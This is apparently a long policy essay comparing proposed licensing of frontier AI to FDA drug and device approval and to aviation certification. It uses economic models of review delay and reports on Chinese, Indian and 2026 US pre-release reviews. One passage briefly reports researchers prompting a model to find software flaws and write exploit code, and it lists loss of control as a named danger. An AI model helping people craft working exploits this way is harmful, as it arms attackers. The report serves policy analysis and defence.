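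Medical device rules offer a second reply, because they already allow for software that changes. A change plan works when the maker can say in advance what will change and which test will show that the change is safe. *Certified Safe* proposes something similar for AI developers, who would forecast a model's abilities before training and explain any surprises. But the paper also raises the concern that abilities may appear without warning, and a change plan would miss these.

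Medical AI is much narrower than a frontier model, yet people still disagree about how to regulate it. RealClearHealth's *The FDA's AI Double-Talk* (2026) repeats the complaint that the existing regulatory routes are "burdensome and ill-suited to the rapidly evolving nature of AI". Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, wants Congress to write a separate framework for AI models that academic hospitals develop and use. He would neither treat these models as commercial devices nor leave them unregulated, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*.

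### Aircraft as the closer model

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Dario Amodei compared frontier AI to cars, aircraft and drugs, but proposed a regulator modelled mainly on the Federal Aviation Administration rather than the FDA. Under his proposal, outside testers would examine the largest AI models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release. Amodei also wants the FDA to move faster, because he expects AI to produce more drug candidates than the present system can handle.

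Aircraft resemble models in some useful ways. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) explains that the FAA issues a type certificate for a design and a production certificate for making copies of it. Copies of a model are identical. Engineers test a prototype aircraft on the ground and in the air against a list of requirements, without needing thousands of patients or years of follow-up. For models, Amodei's four dangers would serve as that list. An examiner who only has to look for named dangers doesn't need the model to have an intended use, which removes one of the worst problems with the FDA comparison.

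American commercial aviation also has an impressive safety record. *Certified Safe* counts two deaths from 2010 to its publication in 2024, with more than ten million flights a year. (In January 2025, an airliner and an army helicopter collided in crowded airspace near Washington, killing 67 people, but the cause was not a failure of aircraft design.) The industry's leaders even asked for regulation, backing the Air Commerce Act of 1926 because they thought nervous passengers would hold the business back. Some AI companies might reason the same way.

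The safety standards for aircraft software are hard to apply to neural networks. DO-178, the main such standard, requires engineers to trace code back to written requirements and test it against them. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) takes this as evidence that strict, measurable safety thresholds are possible for very complex systems, and that AI rules merely lack them. But the method relies on engineers writing the program's behaviour into its code. A neural network learns its behaviour from data, and its billions of parameters do not correspond to requirements that an engineer could check.

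Aviation has not yet settled how to certify machine learning for its own aircraft. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes a clash between machine learning, which proceeds by repeated trial and adjustment, and aviation standards, which expect fixed stages with a document for each. It cites a literature review that found no single certification method sufficient at every level of criticality. The networks in question each do one narrow job, and if engineers cannot yet certify those, the FAA has no standard that regulators could borrow for a general-purpose model.

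Aircraft certification is also designed for pilots who intend to fly safely. It protects passengers against weather, worn parts and honest mistakes, while security staff and locked doors protect them against hijackers. Two of Amodei's four dangers, cyberattacks and biological weapons, come largely from people misusing the model. The comparison works better for loss of control, which is more like a mechanical fault.

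David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump who opposes the regulator Amodei wants, called it "a DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences, as Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) reports. Sacks was referring to the queues, but the driving test also has a pass mark that examiners and applicants both understand, and no AI proposal has one.

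### Which parts survive

The FDA's final approval, the stage people usually have in mind when they make the comparison, is poorly suited to frontier models. It requires a finding that a product is safe and effective for a stated use, and current tests cannot support that finding for a powerful general-purpose model. Final approval is well suited to many products built on these models, including some that the FDA already reviews.

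The FDA's permission to begin human trials is a better fit. The company has to hand over its evidence, and the agency has 30 days to find a reason to object. Safety tests can supply such reasons, even though they cannot certify that nothing is wrong. A similar review for AI would also capture much of what the AI Now Institute admires about the FDA, because developers would have to produce evidence in a form that outsiders could examine. It would still be a licence, but the developer could proceed if the agency did not object in time.

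The FDA can rely on a 30-day review because a first trial exposes at most about a hundred people, and doctors watch them closely. A public release of an AI model can reach millions in a day. A regulator that adopted the 30-day limit for AI would also need to require a small first phase, so that a new model went to a limited group and reached more people as the evidence came in. The Ada Lovelace Institute suggests starting with researchers. A company can release a model this way, and stop at any point, if it runs the model on its own servers. This doesn't work if the company publishes the weights, since anyone who receives them can pass them on.

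## What delay costs and what review buys

An official who decides whether a product may go on sale can mistakenly approve a harmful product or hold back a good one. Delay is a mistake of the second kind, because people lose a year of benefit when a good product arrives a year late. An agency can always make fewer mistakes of one kind by making more of the other. To make fewer of both, it needs better evidence, but patients and customers also lose something while the agency gathers it.

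The harm from delaying a good drug is much harder to see than the harm from approving a bad one. A patient injured by a bad drug has a diagnosis, a doctor who can report the case, and perhaps a lawyer. A patient who dies a year before a good drug arrives looks like anyone else who died of the disease, and nobody can say who would have lived. Officials therefore get blamed mostly for approving bad drugs. *Judged in Hindsight* (Malladi, 2020) models a regulator who expects outsiders to judge each decision once the facts are known. Such a regulator limits or delays approval even when no new information is coming. A Cato Institute essay on drug approval said there was no obvious way to settle whether the FDA approved or refused drugs too readily, and described the "exceedingly chilly reception" that policymakers gave to people who tried to measure it.

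A delayed frontier model would be more visible than a delayed drug, because a famous company would complain and millions of people would know what they were waiting for. But the products that nobody built on the model would still go unnoticed, as would any model that a smaller company decided not to train.

### The 1962 drug law

The 1962 law that made drug companies prove effectiveness also removed the deadline by which the FDA had to refuse a drug or let it through. *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (Peltzman, 1973) found that companies introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical entities (drugs based on a compound that nobody had sold before) a year from 1951 to 1962, and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970.

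To estimate how much of the fall the law had caused, Peltzman fitted a model to the years 1948 to 1962. It predicted the number of new drugs from the size of the prescription market, spending on doctors and the stock of drugs already developed. For the years after 1962 the model predicted about 41 a year, so Peltzman attributed the whole fall to the law. A comparison with Britain is a rough check on this conclusion. American companies introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as British ones in 1960–61, but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71.

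The drop in new drugs would be no loss if the missing drugs did not work, so Peltzman checked new drugs against the American Medical Association's evaluations. He counted a drug as doubtful if it lacked proof of effect or had a cheaper or better alternative. Of the 80 drugs from 1960–62, 16 were doubtful, compared with 9 of the 94 from 1964–70. Peltzman estimated that spending wasted on such drugs fell from $17.3 million a year before the law to $3.4 million after it, a small saving compared with the value of the good drugs that never appeared. He estimated that the law cost consumers as much as a 5 to 10% tax on drug purchases.

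Peltzman's estimate relies on a prediction from 15 annual observations, and the thalidomide scandal might have made companies and doctors more cautious without any new law. Peltzman also set aside a fall in the share of doubtful drugs, from 20% to about 10%, as statistically borderline. Most importantly for AI, the paper leaves out drug safety, which Peltzman treated elsewhere. Even a study that included safety would provide little evidence about rare disasters if none happened in the years it covered. The same problem affects *Theory, Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020), which concludes that the agency "kills and harms, on net". It compares the years before and after 1962, the United States with other countries, and approved uses of drugs with unapproved ones. These comparisons are much less useful for estimating the harm from the worst drug than for judging ordinary drugs.

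### Faster review and the Vioxx problem

Drug companies pay the FDA fees, and in return the agency has to work to deadlines. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, used drug sales, review times and withdrawal times to estimate the value of the faster reviews. They put the gain at $7–11 billion for producers and $7–20 billion for consumers, or $14–31 billion in total. They also estimated that patients gained the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life by getting drugs sooner.

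They compared this with the harm from drugs that the FDA approved under the new system and later withdrew. Their "extreme upper bound" for that harm was about 56,000 years of life lost, assuming that faster reviews caused every withdrawal and that the withdrawn drugs helped nobody. On these figures, the benefits of speed were at least two and a half times the harm. A related paper by Philipson and Sun put the gain at $18–31 billion and the cost in safety at $16.6 billion at most.

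The upper bound turned out to be too low. Most of the dispute concerns Vioxx, an arthritis drug that Merck sold from 1999 until 2004, when the company withdrew it because it raised the risk of heart attacks. Philipson and colleagues had counted injuries using the FDA's database of side-effect reports, which gave about 1,350 deaths from Vioxx. Doctors, patients and companies send in those reports when they suspect a drug, so the database misses most cases, and the FDA warns against using it to work out how common a side effect is. In 2005 David Graham, an FDA scientist, and colleagues compared Californian patients on Vioxx with patients on similar painkillers. They estimated that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 heart attacks nationwide, 44% of them fatal.

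The lower figure implies about 38,700 deaths. Philipson and colleagues estimated that each death meant 16.2 lost years of life, so a single drug took about 627,000 years. That is twice their highest estimate of the total years patients gained from faster review.

The Vioxx case shows how much one error can change the total when a product is widely used, and a frontier model can have far more users than Vioxx had. It doesn't prove that faster review was a mistake. Another FDA official dismissed Graham's estimate of the deaths as the product of a mathematical model, and nobody knows whether a slower review would have kept Vioxx off the market. Most of the harm came from the five years it took to withdraw the drug, so the case supports better monitoring after release at least as strongly as it supports longer review before.

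### Who waits longest

Reviews take longer when the reviewers have not yet settled what they are looking for. The economist Ariel Stern's *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017) found that the first company to bring a new kind of medical device to the FDA spent 34% longer in review, or 7.2 months, than the companies that followed. That implies a wait of about 28 months for the first and 21 for the rest. The study used 30 years of records, according to Smith School of Business's *Counting the Costs and Opportunities of Medical Tech Regulation*. Stern estimated the cost of the extra delay at 7% or more of the total cost of bringing a new high-risk device to market.

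The FDA's approval times for medical devices had little to do with how novel the technology was, but they shortened once the agency published objective guidelines for that kind of device. So the delays first entrants faced came largely from the agency's uncertainty about its own requirements. Small firms were also less likely to be first entrants, which fits with their having less money to survive a wait. A frontier AI developer is a first entrant nearly every time, and no regulator has published a standard for its products. A new AI agency's early reviews would probably be its slowest, and writing the standard first would remove some of the delay.

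Regulators can also loosen the rules as they learn. Rogers (2023), in *Regulating the Innovators*, compared established types of device that the FDA had moved to lighter rules with types it had not moved. Lighter rules brought more and better new technology, especially from small and inexperienced firms, as well as more competitors and lower prices. The Cato Institute's summary of the study, also titled *Regulating the Innovators*, estimates that keeping 2,500 types of device under the middle tier of rules forgoes up to $55 billion in benefits a year, and adds that deregulation can improve safety. But the FDA had years of experience with the devices in the study and chose which ones to move to lighter rules. The result therefore supports easing review of models whose abilities have become routine, but is much weaker evidence about a model that can do something new.

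### Devices that reached Europe first

The device market also allows a comparison between official approval and private certification. During the period studied, private, for-profit companies called notified bodies certified devices for sale in the EU, while the FDA reviewed them in the United States (*Postmarket Surveillance of Medical Devices*). Europe was often faster. For devices approved in both places, the median gap was one month if the device took the FDA's easier route and 36.3 months if it needed full FDA approval, according to TCTMD's *Medical Devices Approved More Quickly in EU Face More Safety Alerts*.

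*Comparison of Rates of Safety Issues and Reporting of Trial Outcomes* (Hwang, Sokolov and colleagues, 2016) followed 309 new heart, bone and nerve devices that gained EU certification between 2005 and 2010. By January 2016, 62 (27%) of the 232 devices that Europe approved first had a safety alert or recall, compared with 11 (14%) of the 77 that the United States approved first. Adjusted for device type, company size and other factors, the rate was 2.9 times as high for the devices that Europe approved first (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 6.2).

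The European group includes 103 devices that had no American approval. Some of their makers may never have applied, and the FDA may have rejected others. If it rejected them as unsafe, their European approvals are the kind of mistake a review is supposed to catch. The trade magazine 24x7's *Study* raised a fair doubt about the other 129, since it is not clear why a device that both systems accepted should be worse because Europe approved it first.

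Recalls are also an imperfect measure of danger. Within the United States, devices that had passed the strictest review had 2.74 times the recall rate of those that took the easier route, according to *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices*. The FDA reserves strict review for the riskiest devices, whose problems are the most likely to lead to a recall, so the higher rate doesn't show that strict review makes devices dangerous. In the comparison with Europe, the European count may be too low, because European authorities published less about safety problems than the FDA did.

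European patients also gained less from the 36-month head start than its length suggests. Hwang told TCTMD that European doctors hardly used devices without trial results, and that sales picked up once results came out, often from trials run for the FDA. Grennan and Town (2015) reached a similar view using an economic model in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*. They could not distinguish the American level of testing from the level that would do the most good overall, and they calculated that the EU would gain from more testing. Better monitoring after sale could add to those gains.

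This is relevant to the FRONTIER Act, whose verifiers would be private companies that developers choose and pay. But the notified bodies checked mainly manufacturing quality, performance and safety, which is less than the FDA checked, so Hwang's figures can't separate the effect of who did the checking from the effect of a lower standard.

### Before release, after release, or in court

Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2022), in *Regulation with Experimentation*, model when a check before release is worth having for products in general. They divide learning about a product into two periods. Before release, the company pays for tests. After release, evidence comes from ordinary use at no direct cost, but a harmful product hurts people while that evidence accumulates. Throughout, everyone shares an estimate q of the probability that the product is good, which rises and falls with the evidence.

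An authority that cared only about the public would set three cut-offs for q. During testing, it would abandon a product if q fell below the lowest and release it if q reached the highest. Once the product was on sale, the authority would withdraw it if q fell below the middle one. Between the middle and highest cut-offs, the evidence is too weak to release a product but good enough to leave it on sale.

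The company's interests differ from the public's. Suppose a good product benefits society by 10 a year and a bad one harms it by 10 a year, while the company earns 4 a year from either. Left alone, the company releases the product at once and never withdraws it. If a court charges the company for the full damage, a bad product leaves it with a net loss of 10 a year. If the product has a probability q = 0.6 of being good, it is worth releasing, because society's expected gain is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 a year. But the company's expected profit is 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 10 = −1.6 a year, so it abandons the product.

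If a court reduced the penalty so that the company lost only 4 a year on a bad product, the company would expect to earn 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 4 = 0.8 a year and would go ahead. But it would gain or lose only 40% as much as society while still paying the whole cost of testing, so it would give up too early on some uncertain products and release others after too little testing. Full liability works perfectly only when the company earns the entire benefit of a good product.

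A power to withdraw has a different effect, because the company keeps what it earned before the order. If tests are cheap, Henry and colleagues find that the company tests for longer than it would under liability, since a better-tested product will probably stay on sale longer. Under approval, the authority sets the cut-offs for release and withdrawal, and the company decides only how long to keep paying for tests. If most of a good product's benefit goes to other people, the company will stop testing too soon, so the authority should be lenient and shield it from lawsuits. If the company earns nearly all the benefit, it will keep testing bad products for too long, so the authority should keep its standards high and also make the company liable for harm.

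Henry and colleagues see a similar pattern in practice. Lawsuits are the main check on ordinary consumer goods. Drugs, which benefit many people besides their makers, face demanding trials but fewer lawsuits. American courts have not followed the theory consistently. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court protected makers of medical devices with full FDA approval from many state lawsuits. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, it refused similar protection to a drug maker. A legislature that licensed AI models would have to decide whether a licence protected developers from such lawsuits.

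The theory assumes that a withdrawal ends the harm and that the company's evidence is public. Both assumptions are doubtful for frontier models, and the first is false once a developer has published the weights. *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* (Ottaviani and Wickelgren, 2024) examines activities, such as mergers, that are costly to undo and whose effects become clear only after they begin. The authority must then weigh what it could learn by waiting against the cost of reversing the decision.

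A simple inequality shows what a waiting period has to achieve. Let p be the chance that a model is harmful, c the share of harmful models that a review would catch, and H the damage such a model would do before anyone could stop it. Let b be the monthly benefit of a safe model over the one people already use, and T the length of the review in months. Ignoring the cost of the examiners, the review is worthwhile if

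p × c × H > (1 − p) × b × T

Suppose the improvement is worth $1 billion a month, the review takes three months, one model in 100 is harmful, and examiners catch half of those. For the review to be worth the delay, a harmful model would have to cause more than about $594 billion in damage. If examiners caught 90%, the threshold would be $330 billion. If one model in ten were harmful and examiners caught half, it would be $54 billion. The state laws count an incident as catastrophic at $1 billion, which on any of these assumptions is far too little to justify a three-month wait for every model. A pandemic would easily be enough. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows what share of frontier models is harmful or what share of those examiners would catch. But changing either assumption can move the threshold by hundreds of billions of dollars, which is why people who agree about the technology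 can disagree about licensing.

### How fast a risky technology should spread

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) asks more broadly how quickly an economy should adopt a technology that might turn out to be disastrous. In its model, each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. A disaster may make the new technology harmful, and some of the sectors that have switched would then be unable to switch back. The damage grows with the technology's power. Each year without a disaster lowers the estimated chance that one will happen, so waiting gives society information about the risk.

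A sector should switch when

gain now > μ × λ × η × (value lost if stuck)

Acemoglu and Lensman start μ, the current probability that the new technology can cause a disaster, at 20%, twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts. They set λ, the yearly rate at which the disaster would then arrive, at 0.05, and η, the chance that the sector could not switch back, at 0.5. If the new technology grows by 2.6% a year against 2% for the old one, full adoption should take about 40 years. If it grows by 3.8%, adoption should take almost 60.

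Their formula for a single sector helps explain why a better technology should spread more slowly. In a sector where a disaster would do twice as much damage as the technology's output, 20 years without one would bring μ down to 8.4%. At that point, switching gains 11% of the sector's output with the slower technology, and the expected loss is 24%. With the faster technology, the gain rises to 30%, but the expected loss rises to 113%. The sector should wait in both cases, and longer in the second. A sector where the damage is smaller than the benefit should adopt a faster technology sooner.

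Companies bear only part of the damage, so without regulation they would adopt the technology too fast. Acemoglu and Lensman consider taxes on use, which would need to differ by sector, and a "regulatory sandbox" in which low-risk sectors could adopt freely while high-risk ones would have to wait until a set date. Their analysis supports restricting particular uses at least as much as licensing the model itself. They warn against relying heavily on the results, which depend on their assumptions.

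The most disputable assumption is that society learns about the danger simply by waiting. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes instead that harms are discovered only when people use the technology. In an example with a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, a possible harm of 5, and a 10% discount on the second period, someone who considered only the first period would adopt the technology if the chance of harm were below 20%.

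If adoption is reversible, using the technology fully in the first period reveals whether it is harmful, and society keeps it only if it is not. Full use is then worth 1 − 5μ in the first period plus 0.9 × (1 − μ) in the second, which is positive as long as μ is below 32%. So it can make sense to try a technology even when its expected value in the first period is negative. If adoption is irreversible, full use at once is optimal in the model only when μ is below about 12%.

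Frontier models fit both descriptions in part. Tests before release can show whether a model can break into a practice network, but only real use will show what millions of people do with it. Releasing a model on the developer's own servers is close to Gans's reversible case, while publishing its weights is the irreversible case. This is a reason to require long waits for published weights and short ones for hosted models.

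### What a wait does at the frontier

Drug and device makers measure delay against patents that last for years, but AI moves much faster. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tracks progress by time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR estimated that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models had reached up to 27 hours. If the trend holds, the frontier time horizon grows by a factor of 2^(T/3.6) during a wait of T months.

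| Wait | Doublings | Growth of the frontier | Horizon at the end, starting from 27 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 0.27 | 1.2 times | 33 hours |
| 90 days | 0.82 | 1.8 times | 48 hours |
| 12 months | 3.3 | 10 times | 270 hours |

If only one developer had to wait 90 days to release a model, rival models would be able to handle tasks nearly twice as long by the time it came out. After a 12-month wait, the model probably could not be sold as a frontier product. If every developer had to wait equally long, none would lose its place. Users would get each model later, but the frontier would advance at the same speed because developers would keep working on the next model during the review.

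The delay accumulates only if the review also holds up the next model. Suppose a developer produces a new generation every three months, and each generation must wait a month before it can help build the next. The cycle then takes four months, the doubling time rises from 3.6 months to 4.8, and the frontier grows 5.7-fold a year instead of 10-fold. A three-month wait would double the cycle and cut annual growth to about 3.2-fold. Amodei proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build its successor, to slow progress in this way. A rule that applied only to public release would slow research much less.

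These factors don't measure welfare. METR's tasks come mostly from software, and a model that can handle tasks twice as long is not worth twice as much to a hospital or a school. During the wait people keep using the previous model, so they lose only the difference between the two, as in the inequality above. A 90-day review may add only a few days of delay if examiners start while the developer is still running its own tests. But a review without a deadline can last much longer than planned, and the calculation leaves out companies that decide not to train a model at all.

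### A head start for defenders

Delaying a release can also reduce the damage a model does, even if the examiners find nothing wrong with it. Suppose a new model is very good at finding flaws in software. If everyone gets it on the same day, attackers can start searching as soon as defenders do, and they often need only one flaw that nobody has repaired. If the people who maintain operating systems and the software used by banks and hospitals get the model first, they can find and repair many of the flaws before attackers have it. In 2026 Anthropic did this with its Mythos model, giving selected organisations access before the public through Project Glasswing.

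The value of the head start depends on how quickly defenders can repair flaws. If they repair half of the remaining flaws every 60 days, about 71% will remain after 30 days, 35% after 90 days, and between 1 and 2% after a year. Most of the benefit therefore comes in the first few months, while the losses from delay keep growing. If defenders repair half every year, which may be more realistic for old hospital equipment, 84% will remain after 90 days. Publishing a repair can also help attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of a program to locate the flaw, so users remain at risk until they install the repair.

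A wait achieves none of this if nobody outside the company has the model. In Acemoglu and Lensman's terms, the defenders have to be inside the sandbox while everyone else waits. This makes a staged release more useful than a plain ban of the same length, and it doesn't require the government to judge whether the model is safe. But somebody has to choose the defenders, which gives that person or agency power over competing companies. The group also has to stay small enough that the model does not leak.

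Defenders' head start ends when attackers can get a comparable model from any source. If a rival publishes the weights of an equally capable model after 45 days, a 90-day wait gives defenders only 45 days, and at the earlier rate of repair 59% of the flaws remain. The second half of the wait then keeps the model from the developer's customers while protecting hardly anyone. To set a sensible wait, a government needs to estimate how far behind the nearest competitor is, including competitors abroad that its law does not bind.

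A few weeks' delay would achieve much less against biological weapons. A software company can send a fix to every user overnight, but stockpiling protective equipment, developing a vaccine or getting laboratories to screen orders for dangerous DNA can take months or years. At METR's rate, delaying a model with those abilities long enough to prepare for it would span several doublings.

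## Approval in practice: China's filing rules and the US review of 2026

China and the United States have both made AI developers wait for official agreement before the public could use a new model. China does this under regulations from 2023. The United States did it in the summer of 2026, weeks after the president signed an order that disclaimed mandatory licensing. India asked companies to seek permission in March 2024 but dropped the demand within two weeks.

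### China's filing system

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect on 15 August 2023. They cover services offered to the public in mainland China and exempt companies and laboratories that build or use models without offering them to the public. Under Article 17, a provider whose service could shape public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm. Officials interpret this condition to cover almost any public chatbot.

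On paper, the filing looks like a notification. The Measures use the procedure from 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, which let a provider file up to ten working days after launch and give officials 30 working days to issue a filing number. In practice, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, expects companies to file before launching a generative model. A company applies to the regulator's provincial office, which examines the application and passes it to Beijing. The company keeps its service closed to the public until it receives a number.

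The security assessment has a published pass mark, which no American proposal has. China's cybersecurity standards committee issued a technical document in February 2024 and later turned it into a national standard. The document lists 31 risks, ranging from violations of "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the state, to discrimination and unreliable answers in fields such as medicine. A provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of a sample of 1,000 answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of 300 questions that it ought to refuse. It may refuse no more than 5% of another 300 that it ought to answer, on subjects such as China's political system, history and ethnic groups, so a company cannot pass by making its chatbot silent on politics.

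The company runs these tests itself or hires a firm to run them, and then officials ask the model their own questions. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2024 that many of the officials' questions concerned political sensitivities and President Xi Jinping. Although the standard was numerical, one company in Hangzhou failed without learning clearly why. It asked its competitors what might be wrong and passed on the second attempt, after a process that took months.

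The regulator had listed 302 filed services by the end of 2024 and more than 700 by the end of 2025. Applications built on a model that already has a filing number go through a lighter registration with provincial offices.

The filing system delayed the first Chinese chatbots. Baidu presented its Ernie Bot in March 2023 but opened it to everyone only on 31 August, when the regulator cleared a first batch of services. Chinese companies have still released capable models often. Moonshot AI, for example, published the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026. The exemption for research probably helps. A company that posts weights publicly is not obviously offering a service to the Chinese public, so the filing rule constrains open-weight releases much less, even though nobody can withdraw them.

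China's experience eases some fears about licensing, since the state has required prior approval for hundreds of services a year without stopping its industry. But it is poor evidence that approval catches catastrophic risk. The standard lists malware and biological and chemical weapons as risks providers should pay attention to, but its numerical tests are about content. The committee could set a pass mark for content because an examiner can judge whether a sentence is forbidden by reading it.

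### India's fortnight

On 1 March 2024 India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology told internet platforms to get the government's explicit permission before offering Indian users any AI model that was "under-testing" or unreliable. The advisory followed a row over what Google's Gemini chatbot had said about Prime Minister Narendra Modi. It warned of penalties for companies that ignored it, but did not define "unreliable", set a test or give officials a deadline. Founders and investors protested, and within days a minister said the advisory was aimed at large platforms, not start-ups. On 15 March the ministry replaced it with a version that dropped the permission requirement but kept a duty to label unreliable models.

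As written, this was a licensing requirement, but nobody had specified the criteria for approval, who would examine the model, or what would happen if the ministry never replied.

### From Mythos to the June order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Mythos Preview could exploit flaws in major operating systems without human help. The company had given the model to about 50 organisations so they could repair their software. The White House then opposed Anthropic's plan to add about 70 more, citing national security and doubts that the company had enough computing power.

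At that time the government tested models only by agreement. OpenAI and Anthropic had been giving CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, access to their models since 2024. Google, Microsoft and xAI joined on 5 May, by which time CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments (Tillipman, 2026, *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*). Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director was also discussing a plan for the Pentagon to test models that federal, state and local governments use.

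On 6 May Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said the White House was studying an order that would allow the public release of new models only after "they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026). Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, reportedly played down the idea inside the administration, and officials rewrote the draft order to forbid mandatory licensing. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI "czar", still worried that voluntary reviews might later become mandatory, Tech Policy Press reports. The White House invited technology executives to a signing ceremony but cancelled it hours beforehand, reportedly after calls from Sacks and others.

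Twelve days later, on 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, with the longest period of government access cut from 90 days to 30. Under Section 3 of the order, as published in the Federal Register, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) determines which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified benchmark of a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. Other agencies had 60 days to design a voluntary framework through which developers could ask whether a model was covered, give the government early access, and help choose "trusted partners" who would get the model before everyone else.

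The 30 days cover only the period before the release to those partners, and the order sets no limit on the time between that release and a public launch. A company that followed every step could therefore wait more than 30 days to launch publicly.

The same section contains the clause ruling out mandatory licensing, which is the administration's main evidence that review is voluntary. On the day of the signing, Sacks responded to fears of an "FDA for AI" by pointing out that the order expressly forbids a new licensing regime, according to NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the order.

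The administration gave up little by including the clause, because the president could not have created a licence by order alone. Just Security notes that a mandatory permit would need either an existing statute, which the order does not cite, or a new one from Congress, and that courts would quickly block an attempt without either. But an existing statute did let officials require a licence for particular goods and technologies, and the Commerce Department used it ten days later.

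### Export controls on Fable and Mythos

Anthropic released two versions of a new model on 9 June. Fable 5, with strong safeguards, went to the public, and Mythos 5, with fewer, went to a small group of organisations for defensive security work. Neither launch needed permission, but Anthropic had worked for weeks with the US government, the British AI Security Institute and private testers to look for ways around Fable's safeguards.

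On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter barred every foreign national from accessing either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, and gave no specific details of the security concern. American export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export. Anthropic could not check its customers' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

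The concern came from researchers at Amazon, who had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable ones, including a Chinese open-weight model, found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models tested on the exploit reproduced it. If that is right, the order removed a capability that anyone could get elsewhere. Anthropic has a stake in the matter, however, and the government gave the company its evidence orally, so outsiders have only Anthropic's tests to judge by.

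The government lifted the restrictions in steps. On 26 June it let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls, writing that "a license is no longer required" for exports of the models, as Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports. Fable 5 became available again the next day. According to DW, Lutnick tied the decision to commitments by Anthropic in a letter that Reuters saw, including one to look for security problems proactively and deal with them.

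The company had also trained a new safety classifier, a smaller model that screens requests, which blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It also blocked harmless requests from programmers more often. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its strongest models and their safeguards, staff to work with the examiners, and computing power for official tests. The whole process took 18 days.

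### OpenAI waits for a green light

OpenAI was about to launch GPT-5.6 while Fable was still offline. On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the White House Offices of the National Cyber Director and of Science and Technology Policy had asked the company to restrict the model to government-approved partners. This was the first time the US government had asked an American developer to limit a model before release.

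OpenAI complied the next day. About 20 companies got the model, and accounts differ on who chose them. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) says the government had approved their participation, while OpenAI wrote only that it had shared the names with the government. Sam Altman called the limited launch "bad news" and said the company had planned open access. On 9 July, 13 days after the preview began, OpenAI released the model to the public after receiving what it called a green light from government leaders. Fortune (2026) reported that Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, in which OpenAI made many changes. The request for the limit had come from other offices.

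The voluntary framework did not yet exist, since the order had set its deadline for the start of August, and the government reviewed GPT-5.6 without a written procedure. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called the result "opaque, almost vibes-based" in remarks that PYMNTS repeated, and blamed it on a failure to hire experts beforehand.

### The framework few people have read

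The White House said on 3 August that the framework was finished, but declined to publish it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that an official said the administration did not have to broadcast everything that was unclassified, and that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Companies that came to a meeting the next day could read the final text but not copy or photograph it.

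The known details come from people who were briefed. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the document covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but defines neither term clearly. Several officials, rather than a single office, conduct the review. The government must keep a model in a high-security environment and log who uses it. Officials encouraged companies to send models that are nearly ready for release instead of early versions. A later Axios report said the text contains no process for reporting incidents to the public.

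The framework excludes open models and states that nothing in it restricts them after release. This spares small developers and pleases supporters of open AI. It also means the review covers hosted models but not published weights, the opposite of what a rule designed to prevent irreversible harm would do.

Groups that seldom agree criticized the framework's secrecy. Fortune (2026) reported that Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stronger regulation, said a rulebook for protecting the public does not work if only technology companies know what is in it. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute told Semafor that the administration was creating a "de facto licensing regime" more arbitrary than anything under Biden. Semafor also heard that companies left out of the briefing might not volunteer for review because they knew too little about it. The framework was still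 unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders could not establish, including which models the framework covers and whether developers may share them with foreign governments.

### The September accord and after

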